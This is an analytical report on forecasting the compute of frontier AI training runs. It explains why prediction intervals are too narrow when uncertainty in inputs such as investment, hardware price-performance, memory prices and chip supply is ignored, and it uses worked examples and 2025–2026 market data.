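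The result goes back to Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, who presented formulae for a single equation and for a complete system of equations. Standard software, however, reports only σ² + x'Vx. For one input and T past observations, *Forecasting with regression* gives the 95% interval as

forecast ± 1.96 σ √(1 + 1/T + (x − x̄)² / ((T − 1)s²))

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the past inputs. The 1 under the root stands for the residual, and the other two terms stand for parameter error. The interval widens as x moves away from its past average, but only because the fitted line is less reliable there. The formula has no term for an error in x itself. In Stata's *forecast exogenous*, a manual entry for a statistics package, the user must fill in every exogenous variable over the whole forecast horizon before the program will solve the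 model. Each entry is a single number with no spread around it. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) names this omission as the main reason why regression intervals are too narrow, and adds that most business forecasting programs still supplied only the standard formula.

The omission can matter little when the input's coefficient is small, even if the input is poorly forecast. In the textbook chapter's simple model, the quarterly growth of US consumption equals 0.55 plus 0.28 times the growth of income. With income growth at its past average of 0.72%, the 95% interval for consumption growth runs from −0.45% to 1.94%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.61. If the forecaster's error about income growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, it adds 0.28² × 1² = 0.08 to the variance, compared with 0.37 from residual and parameter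 error together, and the interval should be only about 10% wider.

*Forecasting with Exogenous Regressors*, part of the documentation for the Python time-series package arch, has an example at the other extreme. It simulates a series that depends on two inputs, with coefficients of 2 and −2. Each input is subject to random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. With the inputs fixed at their forecast values, the standard deviation of the simulated outcomes one step ahead is 1.08. When the inputs vary too, the formula adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 3.0. The simulation, with only 100 runs, gives 3.2. Ten steps ahead, the standard deviation is 1.5 with fixed inputs and 9.2 with varying ones. If the errors are normal, a 90% interval based on the 1.5 figure would contain about 22% of outcomes. The inputs are strong and volatile by design, so the sixfold gap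 is no guide to the size of the gap in compute forecasts. It does show that an interval can be far too narrow even when the model itself is almost perfect.

Turning the formula's variance into a 90% interval requires knowing the shape of the distribution. McCullough showed in *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) that the forecast error is not normal even when the errors in the input forecasts are. The product vu causes this, because multiplying two normal errors does not give a normal one. It makes little difference when the coefficients are precise.

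### A three-year example

The same calculation works for a forecast of the largest training run three years ahead, in log10 FLOP, so that one unit is one OOM. The numbers below are illustrative, although the growth-rate error matches Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. Suppose that individual runs scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the fitted growth rate has a standard error of 0.053 OOM a year, which becomes 0.159 after three years. Leaving aside any error in the starting level, the 90% interval extends this far on each side:

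1.645 × √(0.25² + 0.159²) = 1.645 × 0.296 = 0.49 OOM

The published range would run from about a third of the central figure to three times that figure.

Investment, price-performance and duration may each grow faster or slower than the trend implies. The logarithm of compute is the sum of the logarithms of these inputs, so every coefficient is exactly 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. The joint term is therefore zero. If the input errors are also independent, b'Ωb is the sum of their variances.

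Suppose the errors in yearly growth have standard deviations of 0.15 OOM for investment, 0.05 for price-performance and 0.04 for duration. For investment, a central estimate of 2.5x a year then has a 90% range of about 1.4x to 4.4x. Suppose also that the errors persist, so that an input growing more slowly than forecast in the first year is still doing so in the third.

| Source of error | Standard deviation per year | Standard deviation after three years | Variance | Share of total |
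|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the trend | does not build up | 0.250 | 0.063 | 19% |
| Fitted growth rate | 0.053 | 0.159 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Investment | 0.15 | 0.450 | 0.203 | 62% |
| Price-performance | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 7% |
| Duration | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.014 | 4% |
| Total | | 0.572 | 0.327 | 100% |

The half-width of the 90% interval is now 1.645 × 0.572 = 0.94 OOM, nearly twice its previous value. The interval runs from about a ninth of the central figure to nine times it. If the wider interval is right, the narrow one contains the true value about 61% of the time, not the stated 90%.

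Variances add, and a variance is a squared quantity, so the largest error dominates the total. Adding uncertainty in investment alone brings the half-width to 0.89 OOM, while adding only uncertainty in price-performance and duration brings it to 0.58. On these numbers, the band around Epoch AI's median scenario would include the two smaller sources of error but omit investment, the largest.

### Lasting and passing errors

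The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors last. A lasting error grows in proportion to the horizon, so if investment grows 0.15 OOM a year more slowly than expected for three years, compute ends up 0.45 OOM lower. If errors are instead independent from year to year, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the horizon. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, it is 0.26 OOM after three years instead of 0.45.

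The next table shows the half-width of the 90% interval at three horizons, with the same yearly errors throughout.

| Years ahead | Inputs fixed | Independent yearly input errors | Lasting input errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.47 |

One year ahead, fixing the inputs narrows the interval only slightly, and by the same amount whichever kind of error they have. Five years ahead, the interval with lasting errors is about two and a half times as wide as the one with fixed inputs. A forecaster could therefore test a method on one-year forecasts, find little wrong with its intervals, and still publish a five-year interval that is far too narrow.

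Real inputs fall between the two cases. If a supplier delivers chips late but makes up the shortfall the following year, the delay has no lasting effect, whereas a loss of investor confidence could hold down spending growth for several years.

### How often intervals contain the outcome

The direct way to test a prediction interval is to measure its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The best-known measurements come from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that forecast a series from a weighted average of its past values, with the most recent counting most. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) derived prediction intervals for every method in the family and applied the methods to the series from two forecasting competitions, the M-competition and the M3-competition.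 It then compared the intervals with observations not used to fit the models. Hyndman later reported in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, that intervals with a stated probability of 95% may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have had to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

These methods have no exogenous inputs, so the shortfall cannot come from omitting b'Ωb. Hyndman's explanation is that intervals from time-series models generally allow for the random error term but not for errors in the parameters, a wrong choice of model, or a change in the process that produces the data. The 71% to 87% coverage therefore does not measure the effect of treating inputs as fixed. A model with inputs can have all of these problems and input errors as well.

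*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of model choice. The simulation generated 10,000 artificial series of 100 observations, all from the same type of process, and used the first 90 observations of each to forecast the last ten. When the program was given the form of the model and had to estimate only its coefficients, the 80% and 95% prediction intervals contained just under their stated share of the actual values. When it also had to work out the form from the data, that share was clearly lower, and it fell further for forecasts further ahead. Real data would normally give worse results, because the simulated process never changed and the correct model was always among the candidates.

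For models with inputs, the evidence comes more from theory and case studies. Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, reviewed why intervals tend to contain too few outcomes. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, lists the need to forecast exogenous variables among the reasons, along with non-normal errors, a wrong model, estimated parameters and changes in the process over time. He thinks parameter error is likely to matter much less than uncertainty about the model, except perhaps with fewer than about 50 observations. Tashman considers the problem especially bad for causal models and uses a case study to show how serious it can be. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* also includes a case study, which tested a regression out of sample from successive starting points. The errors agreed with approximations that include the input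 term, and showed that the standard formula can seriously understate the variance. This supports the approximations on real data, but only in a single case.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, examined an expensive failure of this kind. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios, each with its own assumptions about supply, demand and growth. In their report, they concentrated on one "reference" scenario, which they described as a plausible median case, but they warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast. Under that scenario, the average of the ten models for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the differences between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price that year was about $13.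 Other institutions had made similar forecasts, and by one estimate governments and companies invested $500 billion based on them.

Draper recalculated the range using only information available in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the other 11 either 4% or 8%, then added an allowance for predictive error, which the working group had not estimated. The 90% range became $20 to $92, three times as wide. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, another 40% from differences between models within a scenario, and 20% from predictive error. The split depends partly on Draper's judgement, because he chose the probabilities and the size of the predictive error, but he reports that other reasonable probabilities led to similar conclusions.

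Even the wider range missed the actual price of $13. Its first percentile was $14, so a price that low still had slightly less than a one in a hundred chance. The upper limit had risen by $41 and the lower limit had fallen by only $7, because two of the scenarios had OPEC production dropping sharply, which pushed prices up. The wider range did make $13 a remote possibility, where before it was practically ruled out, and Draper thinks this would have led governments and companies to hedge more. Allowing inputs to vary helps only as far as the forecaster's range for them includes what actually happens.

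### Double counting and offsetting inputs

A simple trend in compute has only one input, time, and its future values are known. *Forecasting with regression* notes that for time trends in general, there is no difference between an ex ante and an ex post forecast. In the formula, Ω is therefore zero and the standard interval is complete. Past swings in prices, budgets and chip supply pushed compute above or below the trend line, so the residuals already include their effects. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for each of these factors may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

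In the three-year example, double counting could explain only a small part of the increase. Even if all the scatter around the trend and all the error in the growth rate came from the same three inputs, removing both terms from the total would leave a half-width of 0.80 OOM instead of 0.94, still far above 0.49. But this calculation relies on the assumed size of the input errors, which the objection also casts doubt on. If investment growth often missed expectations by 0.15 OOM a year for several years running, past compute should have strayed far from a straight line. A steady trend would be evidence that the input errors were smaller or offset one another.

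Epoch AI's growth estimates from data up to June 2020 were about 0.22 OOM a year above the rate since 2018 for the ten largest models, and 0.11 OOM a year below the rate in the longer series for notable models. The combined standard deviation of the three inputs in the example, 0.16 OOM a year, is between these two differences in size. Errors as large as those assumed would therefore be consistent with past differences, although this is weak support because the periods overlap and the samples of models differ.

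Errors in the inputs can also offset one another. When hardware prices rise, a developer that wants to train a model of a certain size may spend more to get the same computing power. Price-performance is then worse than expected and investment is higher, so their effects on compute partly cancel. This corresponds to a negative covariance in Ω. If the errors in investment and price-performance have a correlation of −0.5, the half-width in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.84 OOM. Even a correlation of −1 would leave it at 0.72, because the error in price-performance is much smaller than the error in investment and can cancel only part of it.

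The correlation could also be positive. Cheaper computing power might encourage investors to invest more in training, and developers with bigger budgets might also run their hardware for longer. With a correlation of +0.5 between investment and price-performance, the interval's half-width rises to 1.03 orders of magnitude. The sign depends on why prices change, and a short record in which budgets rose almost continuously gives little information about how developers would react to a large price increase.

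The objection is strongest as advice about which model to use. If developers plan their training runs in FLOP and adjust their budgets to match, compute may be easier to predict than any of its inputs, and a forecast built from those inputs would add errors that the direct forecast avoids. *Forecasting with regression* notes that forecasting the predictors can be harder than forecasting the quantity of interest directly. Chatfield reports that models with several variables are often no more accurate than models with one, partly because they need forecasts of exogenous variables. A well-made trend forecast can have a narrower interval and better coverage than a detailed model whose inputs are uncertain. The trend forecast's interval still has to reflect the errors that such trends make on new data.

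### What past residuals leave out

Residuals from a fitted line understate forecast errors, because the line was chosen to fit the same data. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, explain that errors on new data combine every cause, including random variation, parameter error and a wrong model, while fitted residuals show only how well the model matches the past. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to airline data whose one-step-ahead errors typically had about twice the standard deviation on new observations as on the data used for fitting. Simple trend lines have far less freedom to overfit than neural networks, so the gap is probably smaller for compute. The exponential smoothing models are a closer comparison. They also lacked explicit inputs, and their residuals already reflected whatever moved the series in the past, yet their 95% intervals contained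 well under 95% of the actual values.

The residuals of a compute trend may also reflect prices and budgets less than the double-counting objection assumes. Epoch AI fitted its long trend to 428 notable models, and a university project and a large company's flagship can use very different amounts of compute in the same year. Much of the scatter therefore reflects differences between developers. A change in chip prices or available funding shifts all of that year's models together. Adding more models from the same year does not average out this shared error, but an ordinary standard error treats each model as independent evidence. The true uncertainty about the growth rate is closer to what one would expect from about 16 years of data than from 428 separate observations.

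Residuals cannot reflect an event that did not occur during the sample. Chatfield's examples are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which suddenly changed many economic series. A long halt in chip production would be a similar event for compute. Chatfield doubts that any method of calculating intervals works well after a sudden change in the underlying structure. Lee and Scholtes's alternative, which builds intervals from past forecast errors, has the same limit because it assumes that the statistical behaviour of the process stays the same. They found it fairly robust for forecasts up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations, but a yearly series of the largest training runs since 2010 has fewer than 20.

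The choice of model also determines whether a forecast treats the effects of a past shock as temporary or permanent. Chatfield describes two models that fitted the same data plausibly. In one, the series tended to return to a fixed level after a shock, while in the other the effects were permanent. The second model gave much wider intervals, which proved more realistic when the series rose sharply. The difference in width was much larger than anything due to parameter error.

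A straight-line trend in compute treats shocks as temporary. A year of weak growth puts the largest run below the line, but the forecast for later years stays on the line, as if developers would catch up. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which growth continues from the current level of compute. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM, they contribute 0.41 OOM to the half-width of a 90% interval around a straight line at any horizon. In a random walk, they contribute 0.41 OOM after one year and 0.71 OOM after three.

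With so few years of data, a forecaster can hardly tell which description is better. The difference matters in practice because of the apparent pause since Grok 4 in July 2025. If the pause is real and developers later make up the lost growth, it will not affect the size of the largest run in 2029. If growth only resumes at its old rate, each year of pause makes every later forecast about 0.7 OOM too high, more than the 0.49 OOM that the narrow interval in the example allows on either side.

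## Hardware prices

For a developer with a fixed budget, compute is proportional to price-performance. If hardware prices rise by 15% and stay there, the same budget buys 13% less compute in every later year, a loss of 0.06 OOM. Compute still grows at the same rate, so at 0.7 OOM a year the largest run reaches any given threshold about a month late. A change in the rate of price-performance improvement has an effect that grows over time. If price-performance improves by 1.3x a year rather than 1.5x, the shortfall is also 0.06 OOM after one year, but it reaches 0.25 OOM after four. A forecaster therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from one year of data.

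### A smooth assumption and an uneven record

Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts uses a median growth of 1.3x a year for price-performance, derived from two steady trends. The speed of leading AI chips grows by about 1.4x a year, with a range of 1.3x to 1.6x, and the price of a chip grows by 1.0x to 1.2x a year. The projection starts from Nvidia's H100, at $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including a share of the cost of the server and networking.

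Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows price-performance growing faster, at 1.49x a year since 2023 in constant dollars. The analysis behind it gives a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, which excludes the earlier median. According to Epoch AI, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A forecast that extended the mid-2024 trend in performance per dollar would have been too low by a factor of 2.2 within 18 months. Epoch AI publishes quarterly spending on each main type of chip, along with the chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Average performance per dollar, weighted by spending, was 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024. Growth of 6% a year would have brought it to 1.06 by the last quarter of 2025, but the actual figure was 2.32. The difference is 0.34 orders of magnitude,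 or about half a year of growth in frontier compute.

The opposite mistake is now possible. If price-performance doubled every year for three years, it would improve eightfold. At 1.49x a year, it would improve 3.3-fold, which is 0.38 orders of magnitude less.

A longer record reduces the error. An older Epoch AI estimate of 1.4x a year, applied from the same point in mid-2024, would have been off by 0.16 OOM, about half as much. From Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, which is also 1.49x a year.

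Some features of the measurement limit its use for legal thresholds:

- It averages over all purchases, while a single training run mostly uses one type of chip. At 2025 prices, a developer that moves from the H100 to the GB300 gets about 2.3 times the performance per dollar in one step.
- Developers pay different prices. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the margin that Nvidia charges.
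- The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed gets no credit for the difference. The statutes count operations whatever their precision. On such a chip, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training could double the legal total per dollar (0.3 OOM) without any change in Epoch AI's figure.
- The data end in December 2025, and most chips keep one price throughout. The 1.49x therefore contains nothing about the price rises of 2026.

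### Errors in past technology forecasts

A few years of chip data cannot settle whether price-performance returns to a trend line after a shock or continues from its new level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, got round this by pooling the records of many technologies. They model cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast error is then τ times the error in μ, plus the sum of the τ shocks still to come. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, so

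error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and remains however long the record is. The second comes from parameter error and shrinks with more data. The two terms are equal when a forecaster uses five years of data to look five years ahead. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same data, the expected squared error is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula gives with the estimated K.

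Farmer and Lafond collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year they fitted the model to the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year following another. When the model includes a parameter θ for this correlation, the formula becomes

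error variance = K² × A / (1 + θ²)

A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

A θ of 0.63 fitted the errors well at nearly all horizons. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match those same errors, so the fit is not an independent test, but the fact that a single value worked for so many horizons is some evidence. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. Their selection of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. They used the full records to exclude cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which technologies to exclude.

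Applying the formula to AI chips takes three assumptions. For K, Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with K close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Growth of 49% a year is 0.40 in natural logarithms, which gives a K of 0.32, between their values for transistors (0.24) and for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers (0.38). For m, the record from the P100 onwards supplies nine yearly changes. The last assumption is that the errors are normal and K is known. The 90% interval then extends this far on each side, in OOM:

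| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

With the transistor value of K, every figure would be a quarter smaller.

These intervals are much wider than the growth ranges in the 2025 projection. If Epoch AI's ranges for speed and price are independent 80% ranges, together they extend 0.18 OOM on each side after three years, while an 80% interval from the random walk extends 0.36 to 0.45 OOM. The three-year example in the previous section also looks optimistic, since it used a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM for price-performance, compared with 0.28 to 0.35 here. Using 0.35 raises the example's total half-width from 0.94 to 1.07 OOM and price-performance's share of the variance from 7% to 29%. Investment still has the largest share, at 47%.

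Most of Farmer and Lafond's data are production costs, though, not the prices AI developers pay. Ford and King (2026) put Nvidia's gross margin at 75% in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, so production costs are only about a quarter of its revenue. With a margin that large, prices can rise or fall with demand even when the technology hasn't changed.

### The rise in memory prices

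Memory is the clearest recent case of a hardware price moving against the trend. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a premium form of DRAM, and their servers use ordinary DRAM and NAND flash storage. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same production lines (S&P Global, 2026), so ordinary DRAM became scarcer and more expensive when manufacturers shifted capacity to HBM.

Even forecasts made during the quarter they covered were too low. The market research firm TrendForce first expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 8% to 13% in the last quarter of 2025. On 29 October, four weeks into the quarter, it raised the range to 18% to 23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). A month later its range was 45% to 50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). Prices actually rose by 53% to 58%, well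 above earlier quarterly peaks of around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the rise in contract prices for server DRAM at 64% over the second half of 2025 and about 270% over 2026, though part of the 2026 figure was still a forecast. Combined, these would amount to a sixfold rise in 18 months, or 1.8 in natural logarithms. In Farmer and Lafond's model, with their K for DRAM and correlated shocks, the standard deviation over 18 months is about 0.54 on the same scale. The rise is therefore more than three standard deviations above no change, and the long-run trend in their DRAM data was downward. The comparison is rough because their series covers all DRAM and uses yearly figures, but a forecast interval based on past DRAM prices would almost certainly have excluded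 a rise this large.

News about supply and demand might have improved the price forecasts. *SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting system that searches for relevant events and learns from its past errors. The system predicted memory prices six and nine months ahead, up to June 2026, better than models that used only past prices. But TrendForce's analysts followed the same news closely, and their forecasts were repeatedly too low.

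The increases now seem to be slowing. TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year for general-purpose DRAM. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller increases early in the year and stable prices from about mid-year. Neither firm forecasts a return to the old price level, so the higher prices are a lasting change for compute forecasts.

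### From memory to servers

Server prices have risen by much less than memory prices. Ford and King reported that Nvidia's largest customers will in many cases pay over 15% more for AI servers shipped from early 2027. With a 15% increase, a buyer with a fixed budget loses 0.06 OOM of compute, or about a month, as in the example at the start of this section.

Memory made up 9% of the cost of a Grace Blackwell rack, a cabinet of linked AI servers, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. In the Vera Rubin generation, which began shipping in the second half of 2026, the share is 26%, or about $2 million out of $7.8 million. A Grace Blackwell rack cost about $4 million, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Memory therefore accounts for about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase, and the rest comes from more expensive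 processors, networking, cooling and other parts. The $1.6 million is an upper limit on the effect of memory prices, because some of it may pay for more or faster memory. Without it, the new rack would cost about $6.2 million, and a fixed budget would buy 26% more racks, or 0.10 OOM.

A rack that costs 1.95 times as much as its predecessor has worse price-performance only if it performs less than 1.95 times as many training operations per second. NVIDIA (2026) advertises ten times the throughput for AI agents, but that figure is for running models at scale and is little guide to training performance. A jump in rack prices between generations is therefore weak evidence about the trend in price-performance. A price rise for an existing server model is better evidence, because its performance stays the same.

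Server prices may not yet reflect the full rise in memory prices. HBM prices lagged behind those of ordinary DRAM because suppliers sell HBM on annual contracts, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Analysts quoted in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected HBM prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and UBS expected about 79%. TrendForce's own range in August was 70% to 140%. If the whole memory bill for a Vera Rubin rack doubled and Nvidia passed on only that increase, the rack would cost 26% more.

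### Purchase, contract and rental prices

"The price" of a chip can mean several things, which do not always rise and fall together. List prices are the least useful because most AI chips do not have a single one. Epoch AI instead uses reported transactions, executives' statements and order values to estimate what buyers typically paid. Its estimate for the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

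Large buyers negotiate contract prices for a quarter, a year or longer, and these prices vary by buyer. In mid-2026 several American cloud companies had multi-year agreements that limited price rises for server DRAM. In *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), TrendForce expected most further increases to fall on customers without such agreements and on extra purchases by customers with them. Two developers with equal budgets could therefore face different prices for the same server, depending on when they signed.

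Cloud rental prices, charged per chip per hour, cover electricity, operation and the provider's margin as well as hardware, and they respond quickly to demand. The hourly price of an H100 fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, while its purchase price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025. In spring 2026, however, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, and Tunguz, an investor, noted that the price of Nvidia's newer B200 had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks. The Information found that many cloud providers had raised prices because servers had become more expensive.

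Posted prices also diverged by chip age. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The mix of chips and providers in each group changed over the period, so price changes don't account for all of the movement.

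For the largest runs, the purchase price usually matters more than the rental price, because the forecasts measure investment as the cost of acquiring the hardware. A developer that owns its cluster, or signed a long lease before 2026, did not pay the spring increase. Rental prices matter more for smaller developers approaching 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $20 million at $2.83 an hour and $28 million at a price 40% higher. The higher price might lead some developers to drop or shrink a run, which would reduce the number of models just above the European threshold without affecting the largest runs.

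### When price matters less than spending

Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis ranked hardware efficiency far below investment in importance. That ranking is reasonable for forecasting how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, a level frontier models soon pass, but less reasonable for forecasting when the first model will exceed a higher threshold. Recent spending supports the ranking, because the large cloud companies have increased their budgets so fast that a 15% price rise makes little difference. TrendForce expects their capital expenditure to grow by 98% in 2026.

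However, the analysis may have used too narrow a range for hardware efficiency. Epoch AI's range spans a factor of 10 at most. After five years, the 80% interval from the random walk spans a factor of about 10 with independent shocks and about 20 with correlated ones. The outer scenarios for investment differ by a factor of 33, so investment is probably still the larger source of uncertainty, but by a smaller margin than the analysis suggested.

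Both the sensitivity analysis and the random walk treat price as separate from spending. Epoch AI acknowledges that investment could affect hardware progress but did not model the interaction. In the memory boom, demand for AI hardware raised both budgets and prices. TrendForce expects some cloud companies to raise their capital expenditure further so that they can still buy the number of AI chips they planned. If they do, a forecaster who assumes the extra spending buys extra hardware will overestimate compute.

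TrendForce's figures indicate how large that mistake could be. It expects capital expenditure to rise by another 50% in 2027 and memory's share of it to rise from 47% to 68%. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%. Memory makes up only 26% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack, and capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment, so 68% looks too high and the true effect is probably smaller. But even a modest rise in memory's share means budgets grow faster than the amount of hardware they buy.

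Some companies cannot raise their budgets when prices rise, so they buy fewer servers. TrendForce noted that some cloud providers had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their operations brought in, and it left open whether high memory prices would change their investment plans. If investors also lose confidence because each dollar buys less, spending and price-performance both fall short of the forecast, and the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

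Buyers can also economise on memory. TrendForce reported that cloud companies and server makers were moving some systems from 96 GB and 128 GB modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones, and that Nvidia was considering several HBM configurations for a later chip, Rubin Ultra. A processor with less memory may have the same peak speed and a lower price, which would improve its peak speed per dollar. If it then spends more time waiting for data, expensive memory will have partly resulted in lower utilisation, which a forecast based on peak speed per dollar would miss.

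## Chip supply, power and investment

Developers can buy only as much computing power as the supply of chips and data centres allows. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year. It can keep growing faster than chip supply only if the largest runs use a rising share of the world's chips or run for longer, and both have limits.

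### From wafer to data centre

Manufacturers cut logic dies, the parts that do the calculations, from silicon wafers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply the dies with data, and advanced packaging joins the two with short, dense connections. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers and also does the packaging, using a process called CoWoS. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI estimates that logic production takes place about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, so a larger order to existing factories takes roughly four months to affect chip sales, and new factories take years to build.

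In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI video generation, repeats these figures from Epoch AI, which gives the packaging and memory share as "over 90%", with memory measured by value. The companies do not publish this data, so Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from revenue and average prices, worked out the components from each chip's specifications, and ran a simulation that varied the uncertain values.

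The share alone does not prove a shortage, because packaging and memory of this kind go almost entirely into AI chips. AI chip designers would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides better evidence of a shortage. All three memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Because the share is already high, AI companies can gain little by outbidding other buyers. Suppliers have to build new capacity or convert lines that make ordinary memory, which raises the price of ordinary memory.

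The component in shortest supply has changed over time. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity then rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%. Memory then became scarce, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. Logic may become scarce next, because newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI will take a larger share of output.

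In *Compute Forecast*, the supply model behind the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65x a year. Dean expected a wafer shortage to cut that to about 1.25x after 2027. With chips becoming 1.35x more efficient each year, the computing power produced would then grow only about 1.7x a year.

Finished chips need a building, cooling and electricity before they can run. Installation alone took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lagged by two.

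Epoch AI's dashboard gives 2.1 years as the time needed to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The sites it tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show construction, so the 2.1-year figure leaves out the time spent finding a site and securing a grid connection. It also comes from a small group of very large American projects.

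These delays make the near future easier to forecast. A site due to reach a gigawatt at the start of 2029 would normally be under construction by now and visible to satellites. In the longer term, the supply of power may limit where companies can build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30 GW would be about 90% of the United Kingdom's generating capacity, and that American companies favour states such as Texas, which have abundant gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

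Late construction can also reduce spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The cut was only 3% of its budget, but it means that forecasts of investment and supply can err in the same direction, which widens the interval.

### The share that reaches one training run

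Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Each developer divides its chips between training, experiments and serving users.

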